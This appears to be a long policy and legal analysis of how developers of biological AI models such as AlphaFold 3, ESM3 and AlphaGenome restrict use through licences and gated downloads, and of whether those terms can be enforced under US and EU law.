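The laboratory probably complies with Google's policy too, because the policy's examples mostly concern people who deceive, exploit or injure others. But work with a deadly virus is dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word, and a cautious university lawyer could reasonably ask Google for confirmation. InstaDeep's ban on "harmful" activities is easier to satisfy, since developing a vaccine does not harm anyone. The laboratory is more likely to break InstaDeep's commercial terms, which forbid using a model to help develop any product that will be sold, as most vaccines eventually are.

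Biohub's policy is the most specific and causes the laboratory the most trouble. Its ban on identifying or reconstructing sequences of concern has no exception for vaccines and applies regardless of the user's intentions. Read literally, it covers the laboratory's basic task of working out which viral sequences are dangerous. It would also cover a DNA synthesis company checking whether a customer has ordered part of a pathogen. The policy's separate ban on research "related to" biological weapons could include research on defending against them.

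Biohub presumably does not intend to stop such work, and its platform lets researchers with a legitimate need apply for wider access. A person at Biohub can then review project details that the policy could not anticipate. A licence attached to a download includes no such review, so researchers have to interpret the wording themselves. Some will read it generously, and others may abandon useful work to be safe.

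Developers could avoid part of this problem by writing exceptions. Some RAIL licences, for example, prohibit giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, except in internal research under independent and accountable oversight or when a medical professional oversees the use. A biological licence could similarly exempt projects that an institution's biosafety committee has approved. The terms from Google, InstaDeep, NVIDIA and Biohub contain no such exemption.

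### Whether the clauses add anything to criminal law

Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in many countries. A person willing to risk a long prison sentence is unlikely to be deterred by a licence, and breaking one adds little to the punishment they already face. The police do not need the clause to prosecute. On this view, behavioural-use clauses mainly burden honest users, whose lawyers have to read them, and let developers appear responsible with very little effort. The argument applies most clearly to NVIDIA's ethics terms, because they prohibit only what the law already prohibits.

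Supporters defend these clauses on grounds other than deterring a determined terrorist. Contractor and colleagues describe licences as "a complement to governmental legislation" that can create and spread norms of responsible behaviour. McDuff and colleagues add that legislation takes time while new models appear every month, and that developers know things about a particular model that no general law could include. Their example is a machine translation system with a high error rate, which may be fine for amusement but dangerous for medical documents.

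The delay in legislation is a weak argument for bioweapons, since the relevant crimes do not depend on which tool the criminal used. The argument about norms is more plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Hugging Face counts measure which licences developers chose, or had to choose because of an earlier licence, and do not measure how users behaved. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under such licences, not users. The norm has also not spread far in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A clause can also teach users only about the uses it mentions, and Google's policy mentions phishing but not pathogens.

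A stronger argument for these clauses is that they let the developer act early, on much less evidence than a prosecutor would need to prove a crime. InstaDeep calls its licence irrevocable but may still end it at once if it reasonably suspects a breach. Google reserves the right to restrict any use that it reasonably believes violates its terms. Biohub may monitor its services, investigate, and suspend an account. Without such terms, a customer might have a legitimate complaint if a company closed their account on suspicion alone. These powers are more useful for hosted models, because the developer can close an account but can't take back a downloaded copy. NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement makes the user's rights conditional on full compliance, but it provides for automatic termination only when the user disables a guardrail or files certain lawsuits, not when they break the ethics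 terms.

The clauses can also cover conduct that is careless but not criminal. An amateur who designs a new protein with an open model and makes it in a garage, without checking whether it might be toxic, may have committed no offence, particularly in a country with few rules for private laboratories. Biohub's ban on violating biosafety standards could still apply to that person, whereas NVIDIA's ethics terms would apply only if a law did. The prospect of losing access may deter such a person, because they want to keep using the model and have no reason to hide.

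This is the best argument for the clauses, but it applies only when they forbid more than the law does. The more they forbid, the more often they will also restrict people like the vaccine researchers, unless the developer defines its terms or agrees to consider individual cases.

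## Request forms and gated downloads

When weights are a public download, the developer may never know who is bound by the licence. With gated access, the developer learns something about each person before sharing the weights, but how much varies widely. Some developers record only that somebody clicked a button, while Google asks everyone who requests the AlphaFold 3 weights to name an employer.

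### Six functions of a gate

A gate can identify the user, check their affiliation, review their purpose, record that they accepted the terms, log their downloads, and let the developer withdraw access later. None of the gates compared here does all six.

A username and a personal email address identify an account but not necessarily a person, because anyone can open an email account in an invented name. A university address is better evidence of identity because the university knows who holds it. Stricter identity checks exist, but they were designed for biosecurity.

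Affiliation matters most to developers whose licences depend on the type of user. A developer that excludes companies has to distinguish them from charities, and the name an applicant enters on a form is weak evidence unless someone checks it.

Reviewing users' stated purposes takes the most work, because a person has to read and judge each answer. Some developers ask about purpose without reviewing the answer. An unreviewed answer may still be useful later if the user turns out to have lied, but it does not stop anyone from downloading the model.

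A record of acceptance shows which account agreed to which terms and when. A download log shows who downloaded the file and when. If the developer also marks each copy, it can trace a leaked file to the person who received it. Withdrawing access blocks further downloads, but for people who already have the file, it amounts to an instruction to delete it.

### Requesting the AlphaFold 3 weights

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 without releasing its code, which led to a dispute with other scientists. The company made the code and weights available for academic use that November, according to an update to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024).

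A researcher who wants to run AlphaFold 3 on a university's computing cluster must first fill in an online form for Google DeepMind. The researcher must give their full name, country of residence, work email address and Google account address, along with their organisation's name, country and website. If the organisation has no website, they can link to a LinkedIn page or company listing that confirms it exists. Google presumably asks about countries because of export controls and sanctions, which its AlphaGenome terms mention.

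According to Boston University's instructions for its researchers, the only question on the second page of Google's form is whether the applicant intends to give other people in her organisation access to the weights, for example on a shared cluster. On the last page she reads some text about the terms of use and submits the form.

None of these questions is about what she wants to predict, so a biologist working on a toxin would give the same answers as one working on a plant enzyme. Google also does not ask for an identity document, a supervisor's name or proof of biosafety training.

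Google then decides at its sole discretion. It aims to reply within two or three business days, and Boston University reports waits of a few hours to a few days. A reply within hours suggests an automatic or brief check. If Google approves the request, it sends a link to the applicant's work address. The applicant then logs in with a Google account and downloads a single file of about one gigabyte from Google Drive.

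This arrangement gives Google a modest check on affiliation. If Google requires a university email address, someone who falsely claimed a post at a university would need to be able to read email sent to an address there. Visiting students and people about to leave their jobs would still pass, since they have working addresses.

Google marks each weights file with an identifier unique to that form submission. It may also keep the form, along with time-stamped records of access and downloads, "for an extended period of time" to monitor compliance and investigate violations. It stores these records separately from the person's Google account, and deleting the account does not delete them. If a copy leaked, Google could in principle match the identifier to a name, an employer and a date.

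Researchers at universities, schools and other educational bodies, non-profit organisations, research institutes, government bodies and journalistic organisations are eligible to use the AlphaFold 3 weights for their organisation's non-commercial work. The request form requires the name of an organisation, so an independent researcher could not complete it truthfully, but they can still use AlphaFold Server.

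### What the applicant agrees to

The biologist deals with at least three sets of terms, and each covers a different part of AlphaFold 3.

The code licence, Apache 2.0, is the most permissive. Under the earlier Creative Commons licence, anyone who shared a modified version of the code had to keep the same licence. However, Google DeepMind's repository contains the code for making predictions but not for training the model, so a company that wanted to use the code without Google's weights would have to write a training program and pay for the computing.

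The terms for the weights are much stricter. Users may not publish the file or share it outside their organisation, so even a clearly eligible collaborator at another university has to apply separately. The developers of ESM3 and TxGemma relied on users to pass on the terms, but Google does not have to, because every organisation gets its copy from Google directly. This also keeps the download records useful, since they would soon be out of date if users shared copies privately.

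The ban on commercial use covers both the weights and the predictions, and it includes research on behalf of a commercial organisation. Monash University, which offers AlphaFold 3 on its cluster, tells users to obtain the weights from Google DeepMind themselves and recommends legal advice for any project that has, or may later have, commercial interests. That recommendation is sensible, but many academic projects in structural biology might one day interest a drug company, and few researchers have a lawyer to ask that early.

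Google also bans using the predictions to train models for biomolecular structure prediction similar to AlphaFold 3. Predictions are valuable for training because experimental structures are scarce. The AlphaFold database expanded the supply of protein structures from about 190,000 experimental entries to more than 200 million predictions (The Next Web, 2026). Without the ban, a competitor could run AlphaFold 3 on millions of molecules and train a new model on the results, a process called distillation, which would transfer much of what AlphaFold 3 had learned without copying its weights.

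The ban applies to academics too, even if they plan to give the new model away. It covers only similar predictors, so a laboratory could apparently use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a model that sorts enzymes by function, as long as the work was non-commercial. The ban also doesn't prevent anyone from training a competing predictor on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank.

AlphaFold 3's output terms still apply after predictions are shared, as AlphaGenome's do. A biologist may publish, share and adapt her predicted structures, but she must say clearly what she has changed and that further use is subject to the AlphaFold 3 Output Terms of Use.

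The weights also have a separate prohibited use policy, which the University of Hong Kong lists among the documents its users should read before applying to Google DeepMind.

### Universities and refused requests

Universities usually install scientific software once and let everyone on the cluster use it. Google's form permits sharing within an organisation under the terms and includes a question about whether applicants plan to do so, but several universities have chosen not to. Boston University and the University of Hong Kong require each user to obtain a personal copy, which they say is necessary to comply with Google's terms. Boston University tells applicants to answer "No" to the question about sharing.

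Monash provides the code and the reference databases but not the weights, so that users have to deal with the legal limits themselves. This moves responsibility from the computing staff to the researcher. It also gives Google better records, because a shared copy would carry an identifier tied to one request, however many people used it.

Request forms are mostly an inconvenience for researchers. If a laboratory has ten members, each has to fill in the form and store an almost identical file. At a gigabyte each, the files take up little space compared with the reference databases, but a student who joins for a short project may spend several days of it waiting for access.

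The clearest documented reason for refusal is technical. Boston University's staff and faculty use Outlook for email, and Google rejects their requests if they enter a university address in the field for a Google account. The university advises them to open a Gmail account. Students' university addresses reportedly work because the student system runs on Gmail. These refusals are unrelated to the applicant's research or eligibility, and applicants can avoid them by filling in the field correctly.

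Rejected applicants can expect little help from their universities. Boston University says its computing staff cannot intervene with Google DeepMind, and the University of Münster gives the same warning on its *AlphaFold* page. These notices don't show how often Google turns down eligible researchers, or whether it has ever refused someone because of what they might do with the model.

### AlphaFold 3 for companies

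Companies are still ineligible to download the weights of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, but they can now use the model commercially through Model Garden, a catalogue of AI models on Google Cloud. Google presents it in its documentation as a tool for commercial drug discovery. Customers can submit small molecules of their own design, which matters to drug companies because their most valuable compounds will not be in any public list.

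A customer first requests access to the model, then sets it up on a machine with an Nvidia H100, a chip used for large AI models. The customer's administrators decide which employees may send requests. Each prediction can take up to an hour, and the largest complexes the model can handle have roughly 4,500 to 5,400 units, counting amino acids, DNA or RNA letters and the atoms of small molecules. The predicted structures go into the customer's own Google Cloud storage.

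The arrangement resembles the commercial version of ESM C on Amazon's cloud. Customers can work on confidential molecules but don't receive a file to keep, and Google can end the service. As with EvolutionaryScale's paid terms, the ban on companies is hard to read as a safety measure when Google is willing to sell them this access, although hosting gives Google more control.

Google also offers access through selected programmes. In October 2026, it announced that 200 European scientists would get direct access to its leading scientific tools, including AlphaFold 3, according to Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026).

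### Gates on Hugging Face

Developers can use Hugging Face's request system instead of building their own. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a model's owner can turn on access requests, so that users must agree to share their username and email address before they can open the files. The owner can also ask for other details, such as the user's country or employer, and add boxes that the user must tick.

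The owner chooses between automatic and manual approval. With automatic approval, the user gets access as soon as they submit the request, which is how Google releases TxGemma. With manual approval, the request stays pending until the owner accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face can notify the owner of new requests immediately or once a day. If an organisation owns the model, the notifications go by default to the first five administrators, so a popular model could easily leave a small team with a backlog.

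Manual approval does not guarantee a careful review. Owners can handle requests through a program, so a developer could write a script that accepts anyone with an email address at a recognised university, or could accept every request after glancing at the username. In either case, the user would see only that approval took longer than it does when it is automatic.

Access always belongs to an individual, so each person in a laboratory who wants the files has to request them. This is closer to how universities handle AlphaFold 3 than to a normal software licence, which a university might sign once for everyone.

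Owners under either system can later cancel an approval, which returns the person to the pending list, or reject the person outright. A rejected user cannot open the repository or ask again, and sees a message that the authors have rejected the request. Hugging Face also lets owners download a report on access requests and manage requests for a group of models together.

Hugging Face's access report shows a model's owner who asked for access and what they entered in the form, but not whether they later ran the model, fine-tuned it or gave the files to somebody else. Rejecting a user who already has the weights only prevents further downloads from that account. The gating process does not put a personal identifier in each copy, unlike Google's process for AlphaFold 3.

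Hugging Face says a common use of gating is to give early access to research models before a wider release. Gating suits that purpose well, because a leak matters less when the model will be made public anyway. It is less suited to keeping a model from a determined person indefinitely.

### ESM3's download page

EvolutionaryScale released the small ESM3 model behind a Hugging Face gate in 2024. Visitors could see the file names but could not open the files until they had logged in and accepted the conditions. Approval was probably automatic, since the page invited visitors to log in or sign up "to review the conditions and access this model content" and did not mention a wait or a decision by the company.

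The company asked more questions than Google does for AlphaFold 3. Users had to give their name, country, role, laboratory and institution on a page that Biohub later took over, and describe in their own words how they intended to use ESM3. Other questions were closer to market research, such as whether the user's background was mainly computational or experimental and how they had heard about ESM3.

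A description of the intended use could have helped the company spot a commercial project or a worrying one. If approval was automatic, however, nobody read the description before the user received the weights, so a false answer would have had no immediate effect. Google asks for less information about AlphaFold 3 users but does more to check it.

The form ended with two boxes. In one, users accepted "the CLA", an abbreviation that fits both the Community License Agreement and the Cambrian licence that replaced it. EvolutionaryScale would have needed the date of the request to know which agreement a user had accepted. In the other, users promised to use "this dataset" only for non-commercial purposes, although ESM3 is a model. The company had probably adapted a standard template without changing the word.

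Biohub kept its access gate after dropping the licence the gate was meant to support. In late May 2026 visitors to its page still had to accept the Cambrian Non-Commercial terms, while the model card below stated that the repository was under the MIT licence. The page therefore both banned and permitted commercial use, and anyone who clicked through at that time might reasonably have wondered which licence they had agreed to.

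By late August 2026 Biohub had removed the gate and no longer asked users for a name, an affiliation or an intended use. Its page now shows only the MIT licence. Hugging Face still counts downloads but publishes only a total, which doesn't identify users. The total was 2,406 for the previous month, compared with 3,822 in May, when the gate was still up. Two monthly figures cannot show how the gate affected demand, particularly since Biohub had released newer models in between, but they suggest that no large group of users was waiting for its removal.

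Biohub still takes requests for elevated access to its hosted platform, but these come from researchers who work with controlled pathogens and toxins, not from everyone who wants the model.

### AlphaGenome's weights

Google controls copies of AlphaGenome less tightly than copies of AlphaFold 3, although the two models have similar rules about commercial use. AlphaGenome users may share the weights, and they may also modify the model and distribute the new version. AlphaFold 3 users cannot distribute modified versions outside their own organisation.

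If a university laboratory fine-tunes AlphaGenome on data from a rare blood disorder and sends the result privately to another group, Google DeepMind requires the laboratory to make sure that the recipient is a non-commercial organisation and will use the model only for non-commercial purposes. The laboratory is in effect doing the affiliation check for Google. It must also include the terms and a notice, and mark any files it has changed.

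If the laboratory publishes the model for anyone to download, it must still supply the terms and the notice, but it need not check each recipient. Google's ban on sharing with companies also exempts indirect sharing through an open-source release. A company could therefore get a copy without the laboratory having broken that rule, though the terms would still bar the company from using it. These conditions are practical for scientists, who often need to publish a modified model so that others can check their results. They also mean that Google may know who received the first copy but not who holds later ones.

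The terms refer to information people give when requesting the weights, and Google reserves the right to change the access mechanism at any time. Google could add a stricter form, but this would not affect copies already in circulation unless their holders cooperated.

Google relies heavily on users' own declarations. By accepting the terms, users confirm that they are not in a country under a United States embargo, that Google has never ended their access to AlphaGenome for a breach, and that they are acting on behalf of an organisation. The same terms list individuals among the permitted users, so it is unclear whether an independent researcher qualifies. A person who obtains the weights from another user may make all of these declarations without Google knowing that this person exists.

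Access through AlphaGenome's API has tighter rules about identity. Google DeepMind gives each API user personal credentials, which they may not share even with colleagues, so Google can link requests to an account and close it. But the API terms restrict training less. They forbid training models that predict the effects of genetic variants in a way similar to AlphaGenome, whereas the weight terms forbid training any machine learning model unless they expressly allow it. Google may have wanted a broader ban for the weights because anyone who has them can generate as many predictions as they like without Google seeing any.

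Google Cloud's *AlphaGenome* documentation says companies must pay a licensing fee, which they negotiate with a sales specialist, on top of the cost of the machines. They can run the model but cannot fine-tune it on their private data, although academics who download the weights for free can fine-tune it. The restriction on companies makes sense if Google's main concern is to keep the weights away from commercial competitors, because fine-tuning usually requires much deeper access to a model than running it does.

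Many researchers may no longer need the weights. In September 2026 Google DeepMind published AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains AlphaGenome's predictions for each of the nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. The Next Web reported that the dataset is free for academic use and that commercial access would come through Google Cloud. Geneticists can look up a single-letter mutation without running the model, but they still have to run it to study a long deletion or the genome of another species.

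### Which functions concern misuse

Of the six functions, only reviewing the user's purpose deals directly with misuse before the user has the model. Neither AlphaFold 3's form nor AlphaGenome's terms include such a review, and EvolutionaryScale apparently collected descriptions of intended use without judging them before granting access. Identification and download logs counter misuse indirectly, since they may discourage a person who fears being traced and could help investigators later. They are equally useful for finding a company that has broken a non-commercial licence.

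The affiliation checks mainly screen for commercial ties. Google asks AlphaFold 3 applicants to show that they belong to a non-commercial organisation, but does not ask whether that organisation has safe laboratories or a biosafety committee. Like the later ESM3 terms, these checks separate people by employer, regardless of their intentions.

Google DeepMind considered misuse when it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), which it published at the time, defined biosecurity broadly enough to include accidents and natural outbreaks. The questions on the later request form reflect little of that concern. They would be almost the same if Google's only aim were to keep drug companies from using the weights for free.

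| Function | AlphaFold 3 weights | ESM3, 2024 to mid-2026 | ESM3 now | AlphaGenome weights | Does it concern misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Name, work email and Google account | Hugging Face account, name and country | No | Not for copies passed on by other users | Indirectly, by making users traceable |
| Check affiliation | Organisation's details and a link sent to the work email | Asked, with no sign of a check | No | User's declaration; users check private recipients | Mainly commercial |
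| Review purpose | Not asked | Asked, with no sign of a review | No | No | Yes, directly |
| Record acceptance | Yes, with the request | Yes, through tick boxes | No | Users accept by using the model | Only where the terms ban harmful use |
| Log downloads | Yes, with an identifier in each file | Record of access requests | Public total only | Not for copies passed on by other users | Indirectly, by helping to trace a leak |
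| Withdraw access | Google can refuse further copies | Owner could block further downloads | No | Google can end the right to use and require deletion | Partly, but downloaded copies still work |

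## Whether the terms can be enforced

Google's records can show which researcher accepted the AlphaFold 3 terms and when. To enforce those terms, Google would also need a legal right that covers the breach, a way to discover the breach, a defendant it can identify, and a remedy worth the cost of obtaining it. Copyright supplies the legal right for most software, but it may not for model weights.

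### Copyright in weights

An ordinary software licence has legal force because copying software without permission is illegal. The licence grants permission on certain conditions, and a user who breaks one infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence could be such conditions. The owner can sue anyone who copies the software in breach of them, including people who never read the licence.

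In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that developers probably cannot use copyright to enforce licence terms on model weights in the United States. Their main reason is that American copyright protects only what a human created. The developers of a protein model choose the training data and design the network, but an automatic process sets the individual weights. The United States Copyright Office already refuses to register text and images that a machine produced without a person's creative control, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights.

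They also point out that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, however original. A model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning one kind of data into another, such as a protein sequence into a structure.

The best counterargument is that copyright protects software's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although hardly anyone can read it and its purpose is purely practical. Downloading a weights file makes a complete and exact copy, as software piracy does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. A court might still find enough human creativity in the design of the training to protect the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) found no settled precedent but also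 described copyright in weights as unlikely. If copyright does not cover weights, patents may not either. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that weights are neither expressive works nor discrete inventions.

A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data, on the theory that the weights contain it. American law protects a collection of facts only if somebody selected or arranged them creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most AI training sets qualify, and the claim looks weaker still for a model trained on public archives of sequences and structures, which record facts about nature. The software that runs the model is easier to protect, but users can usually replace it. AlphaFold 3's users don't need to, because Google has released the code under Apache 2.0.

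### What a contract can do

A developer without a copyright can still make a contract. The user promises to follow the terms in return for the file, and breaking that promise is a breach of contract whether or not anyone owns the weights. Most American courts will enforce online terms if the website gave the user reasonable notice of them. Google's request form for AlphaFold 3 should easily meet this standard. The AlphaGenome terms, which people accept simply by using the model, are harder to enforce against someone who got the weights from a colleague and never saw the terms.

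Even a valid contract may be unenforceable under a doctrine called copyright preemption. In the United States, state law governs contracts and federal law governs copyright, and federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress left facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to copy. A company that could forbid copying them by posting terms on a website would in effect have a private copyright in material that Congress meant to leave open. American courts disagree about when a contract conflicts with copyright law in this way.

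The most helpful case for developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a telephone directory on compact disc, and the licence for its consumer version barred commercial use. A customer put the listings on a website and charged for access. The court assumed that nobody had a copyright in the listings but enforced the licence anyway, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. AlphaFold 3 is a close parallel, since Google gives the weights to academics for free and sells access to companies.

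Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, claimed that Google had breached the site's terms of use by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. If Google sued someone for copying its model weights, the defendant could cite this ruling.

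In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected a similar claim by the social network X against a company that had collected and sold public posts. He distinguished contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate from standard terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people. Licences for biological models fall somewhere in between. Users cannot negotiate them, but there are far fewer users, and most are professionals.

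Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to fare worst in court. These bans control copying most directly, but they also restrict competition, so judges may refuse to enforce them on public policy grounds. A copyright might not help much either, because courts can refuse to enforce one that its owner is using to suppress competitors. Google's ban on training a similar model with AlphaFold 3's predictions is therefore legally weak in the United States.

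Non-commercial terms are more likely to be enforced, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*. A court may see such a term as a way of making companies pay, and promises to pay usually survive preemption. Henderson and Lemley object that a developer who wants payment can ask for it, whereas a non-commercial term can shut out competitors no matter what they offer to pay. Google could answer that it sells companies access to AlphaFold 3, although not to the weights.

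Bans on harmful use are the easiest to defend, because they protect the public and have little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think specific bans will do better than vague ones. By that standard, Biohub's rule on sequences of concern is stronger than Google's vague ban on "dangerous" activities. Henderson and Lemley also warn that companies have more financial reason to enforce terms that protect them from competition, so bans on harmful use may be the last to reach a court.

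### People who never accepted the terms

A contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose a university fine-tunes TxGemma and publishes the result with Google's restrictions attached. A student downloads it and uploads a copy under the MIT licence, and a start-up downloads that copy. Google may have a claim against the student, but the start-up has agreed only to the MIT licence. If Google had a copyright in the weights, it could still stop the start-up, because the student had no right to offer the file on different terms.

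If copyright does not protect a model's weights, anyone who passes the model on without its behavioural-use restrictions can free all later recipients from them. Non-commercial licences that allow sharing have the same weakness. For AlphaFold 3, Google avoids part of this problem by requiring every organisation to get the weights directly from Google.

Terms on outputs are even harder to enforce against people who never agreed to them. A chemist who finds an AlphaFold 3 prediction in a journal supplement has made no agreement with Google. The notice beside the prediction might deter a cautious company from using it, but reading a notice probably does not create a contract.

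Other American laws offer little help. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not violate the main federal law against hacking merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Stealing a password to reach a gated file could still be a crime. Trade secret law might help when a developer gives weights only to people who promise not to pass them on. It would be much less useful for AlphaGenome, whose users may publish modified versions.

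### Europe

The European Union, unlike the United States, gives a special right to people who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if they do nothing creative. Developers might be able to claim this right over a carefully curated training set. They probably could not claim it over the weights, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight has no meaning by itself.

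A European court may also have less reason than an American one to reject a non-commercial term just because nobody owns the weights. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the airline Ryanair's website terms, which barred other companies from extracting its flight data for commercial purposes. The court held that when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. National law still decides whether the user accepted the terms and whether they are valid.

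Europe may not differ much on copyright itself. Henderson and Lemley cite work by the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero that raises similar doubts about protecting models under EU law.

Recent European rulings on weights address a different problem, whether a model contains copies of other people's works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians. It found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. Days earlier the High Court in London had rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were an infringing copy of its pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) reports that the London court had no evidence of a memorised picture, although The Decoder's *German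 court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two decisions as a direct contradiction. *World Map Copyright Cases* listed the London case as under appeal in February. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses the Munich court's preliminary ruling of July 2026 on the same subject, which concerned the music generator Suno.

These cases do not decide whether developers own their weights. If a model contains a copy of a song, the rights in that copy belong to the songwriter or publisher. The rulings are also less relevant to protein models, because little of the data used to train those models is creative work.

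### Lost and changed licences

A developer also has to find out about a breach. Some breaches are visible on public sites, because people who upload a modified model often name the original and choose a licence label. Two large studies of AI models, neither specific to biology, have used these labels to see what happens to licences as people reuse models.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked modified models to their originals. In about 15% of 320,065 such links, the modified model had a different licence from the original. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best explained these changes, and 84% of the changes followed this order. It goes roughly from restrictive and company-written licences to permissive and share-alike ones, though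 some non-commercial licences come after Apache 2.0. Some users had replaced a Creative Commons non-commercial licence with the MIT licence.

Laufer and colleagues found that about 85% of the modified models kept the original licence. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but that may be true only of those who changed the licence. They also found that a modified model's card is, on average, about half as long as the original's, so a restriction explained only in the card could easily disappear.

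In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which software used which AI models. They gathered licence data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They checked the code for about 11,000 patterns that show a program loading or running a model, to exclude programs that only named one in a comment. This left 136,375 software repositories that used 6,999 models. They used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each repository and a set of rules to compare them with the model's licence.

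The rules flagged 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository as violations. Only 6.7% of the links from non-commercial models led to software with a non-commercial licence. For licences written for machine learning, many of which restrict particular uses, the figure was 0.4%. Most of the software had a permissive licence.

These numbers probably overstate how often people break the terms. A program's licence normally covers the program, and the model it loads can keep its own licence. AlphaFold 3, for example, has permissively licensed code but a separate licence for its weights. Publishing an MIT-licensed tool that downloads a non-commercial model from Hugging Face therefore does not necessarily give anyone commercial rights in the model. Jewitt and colleagues counted a machine-learning licence followed by a permissive one as a violation because machine-learning licences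 commonly require software to include the original terms. This pattern accounts for 84.9% of the violations they found, and without it the rate would fall to about 5%. The rate was 3.2% when they applied a European Commission compatibility table that does not cover the newer machine-learning licences.

The study is better evidence that users lose sight of the terms. A company that finds an MIT-licensed program on GitHub may assume that it can use everything the program loads, and unknowingly run a non-commercial model. About 12,600 of the flagged links connected a non-commercial model to permissively licensed software. Jewitt and colleagues also built a tool that checks licences automatically and suggests compatible ones. It found a suitable licence for 86.4% of the flagged software, so a developer could probably resolve many cases by email.

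Neither study can detect people who hide what they are doing, because both rely on public records and labels that users supply. Somebody who renames a model and leaves out its origin may not appear in the data. A company that runs the weights on its own computers leaves no public record, and its results may not reveal which model it used, because different models can predict much the same structure for a protein. Even the identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file is useful only once Google has a copy of the leaked file.

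### The LLaMA leak and takedown notices

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted the whole package on an anonymous internet forum, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put copies on public code and model-sharing sites, and Meta began sending takedown notices.

Under a 1998 US law, a website that removes material after a copyright complaint can avoid liability for its users' infringement. The person who uploaded the material can contest the complaint. On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a notice about one repository and its "forks", the copies that other users had made (Meta, 2023). Because there were more than 100 forks and Meta alleged that all or most infringed in the same way, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. GitHub acted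 within about a day, and no court had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the material.

Takedown notices are fast because the website doesn't have to examine the claim closely. They also let the sender act without knowing who uploaded the file. But they only reach copies that a website hosts. Meta eventually stopped sending them because the model had spread widely and some recipients had begun to contest the notices. Notices also depend on a copyright claim. If an American court ruled that nobody can own weights, developers would have much less to claim in a notice.

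Websites can also remove models under their own rules. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" because so many researchers and companies publish their models there. If Hugging Face agreed to remove unauthorised copies of a biological model, casual users would have more trouble finding them, regardless of how a court ruled on copyright.

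Lawsuits are much rarer. In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even in cases of obvious misuse. Their examples were chatbots and image generators, not biological models. They suggest that AI companies are wary of setting a precedent because many collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that trains only on public biological archives has less to fear from such a precedent. But Google also runs a search engine and trains chatbots, so a ruling that made website terms easier to enforce could cost it more than AlphaFold 3 earns.

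Public authorities can act without relying on a licence. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used open image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The case was based on legislation, and the models' developers did not have to take part.

Terms that might fail in court can still influence people who want to avoid a dispute. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) argues that suppliers may settle who owns AI outputs through their terms while legal scholars are still debating who should. Some universities already treat Google's terms as fully enforceable by requiring every researcher to obtain a separate copy of AlphaFold 3. Small projects may also comply quickly. One open-source group removed its modified versions of Meta's Llama models after receiving a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic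 has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

### One leaked file, two recipients

A university researcher could obtain the AlphaFold 3 weights properly and then break Google's terms by giving them to someone outside the university, such as a drug company or an anonymous individual.

If a researcher passes the weights to an American drug company, Google has a good contract claim against the researcher, but the researcher probably can't pay much. The company never filled in Google's form, so Google needs a different claim against it. Google could argue that the company knowingly persuaded the researcher to break a contract, or that it took a trade secret. The company would answer that Google is using the first claim to control copying without a copyright, and that a file held by many universities is no longer secret. Google's position would be stronger if one of the company's employees had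 filled in the form and lied about where they worked.

Google would see nothing unusual from outside, but the breach would leave emails, computer logs and laboratory records inside the company, and several people would know about it. One of them might complain after leaving. The company might mention AlphaFold 3 in a patent application, or a prospective buyer might ask for proof of its software licences. If Google sued, the court could order the company to hand over its records, and the identifier in the file would lead back to the researcher.

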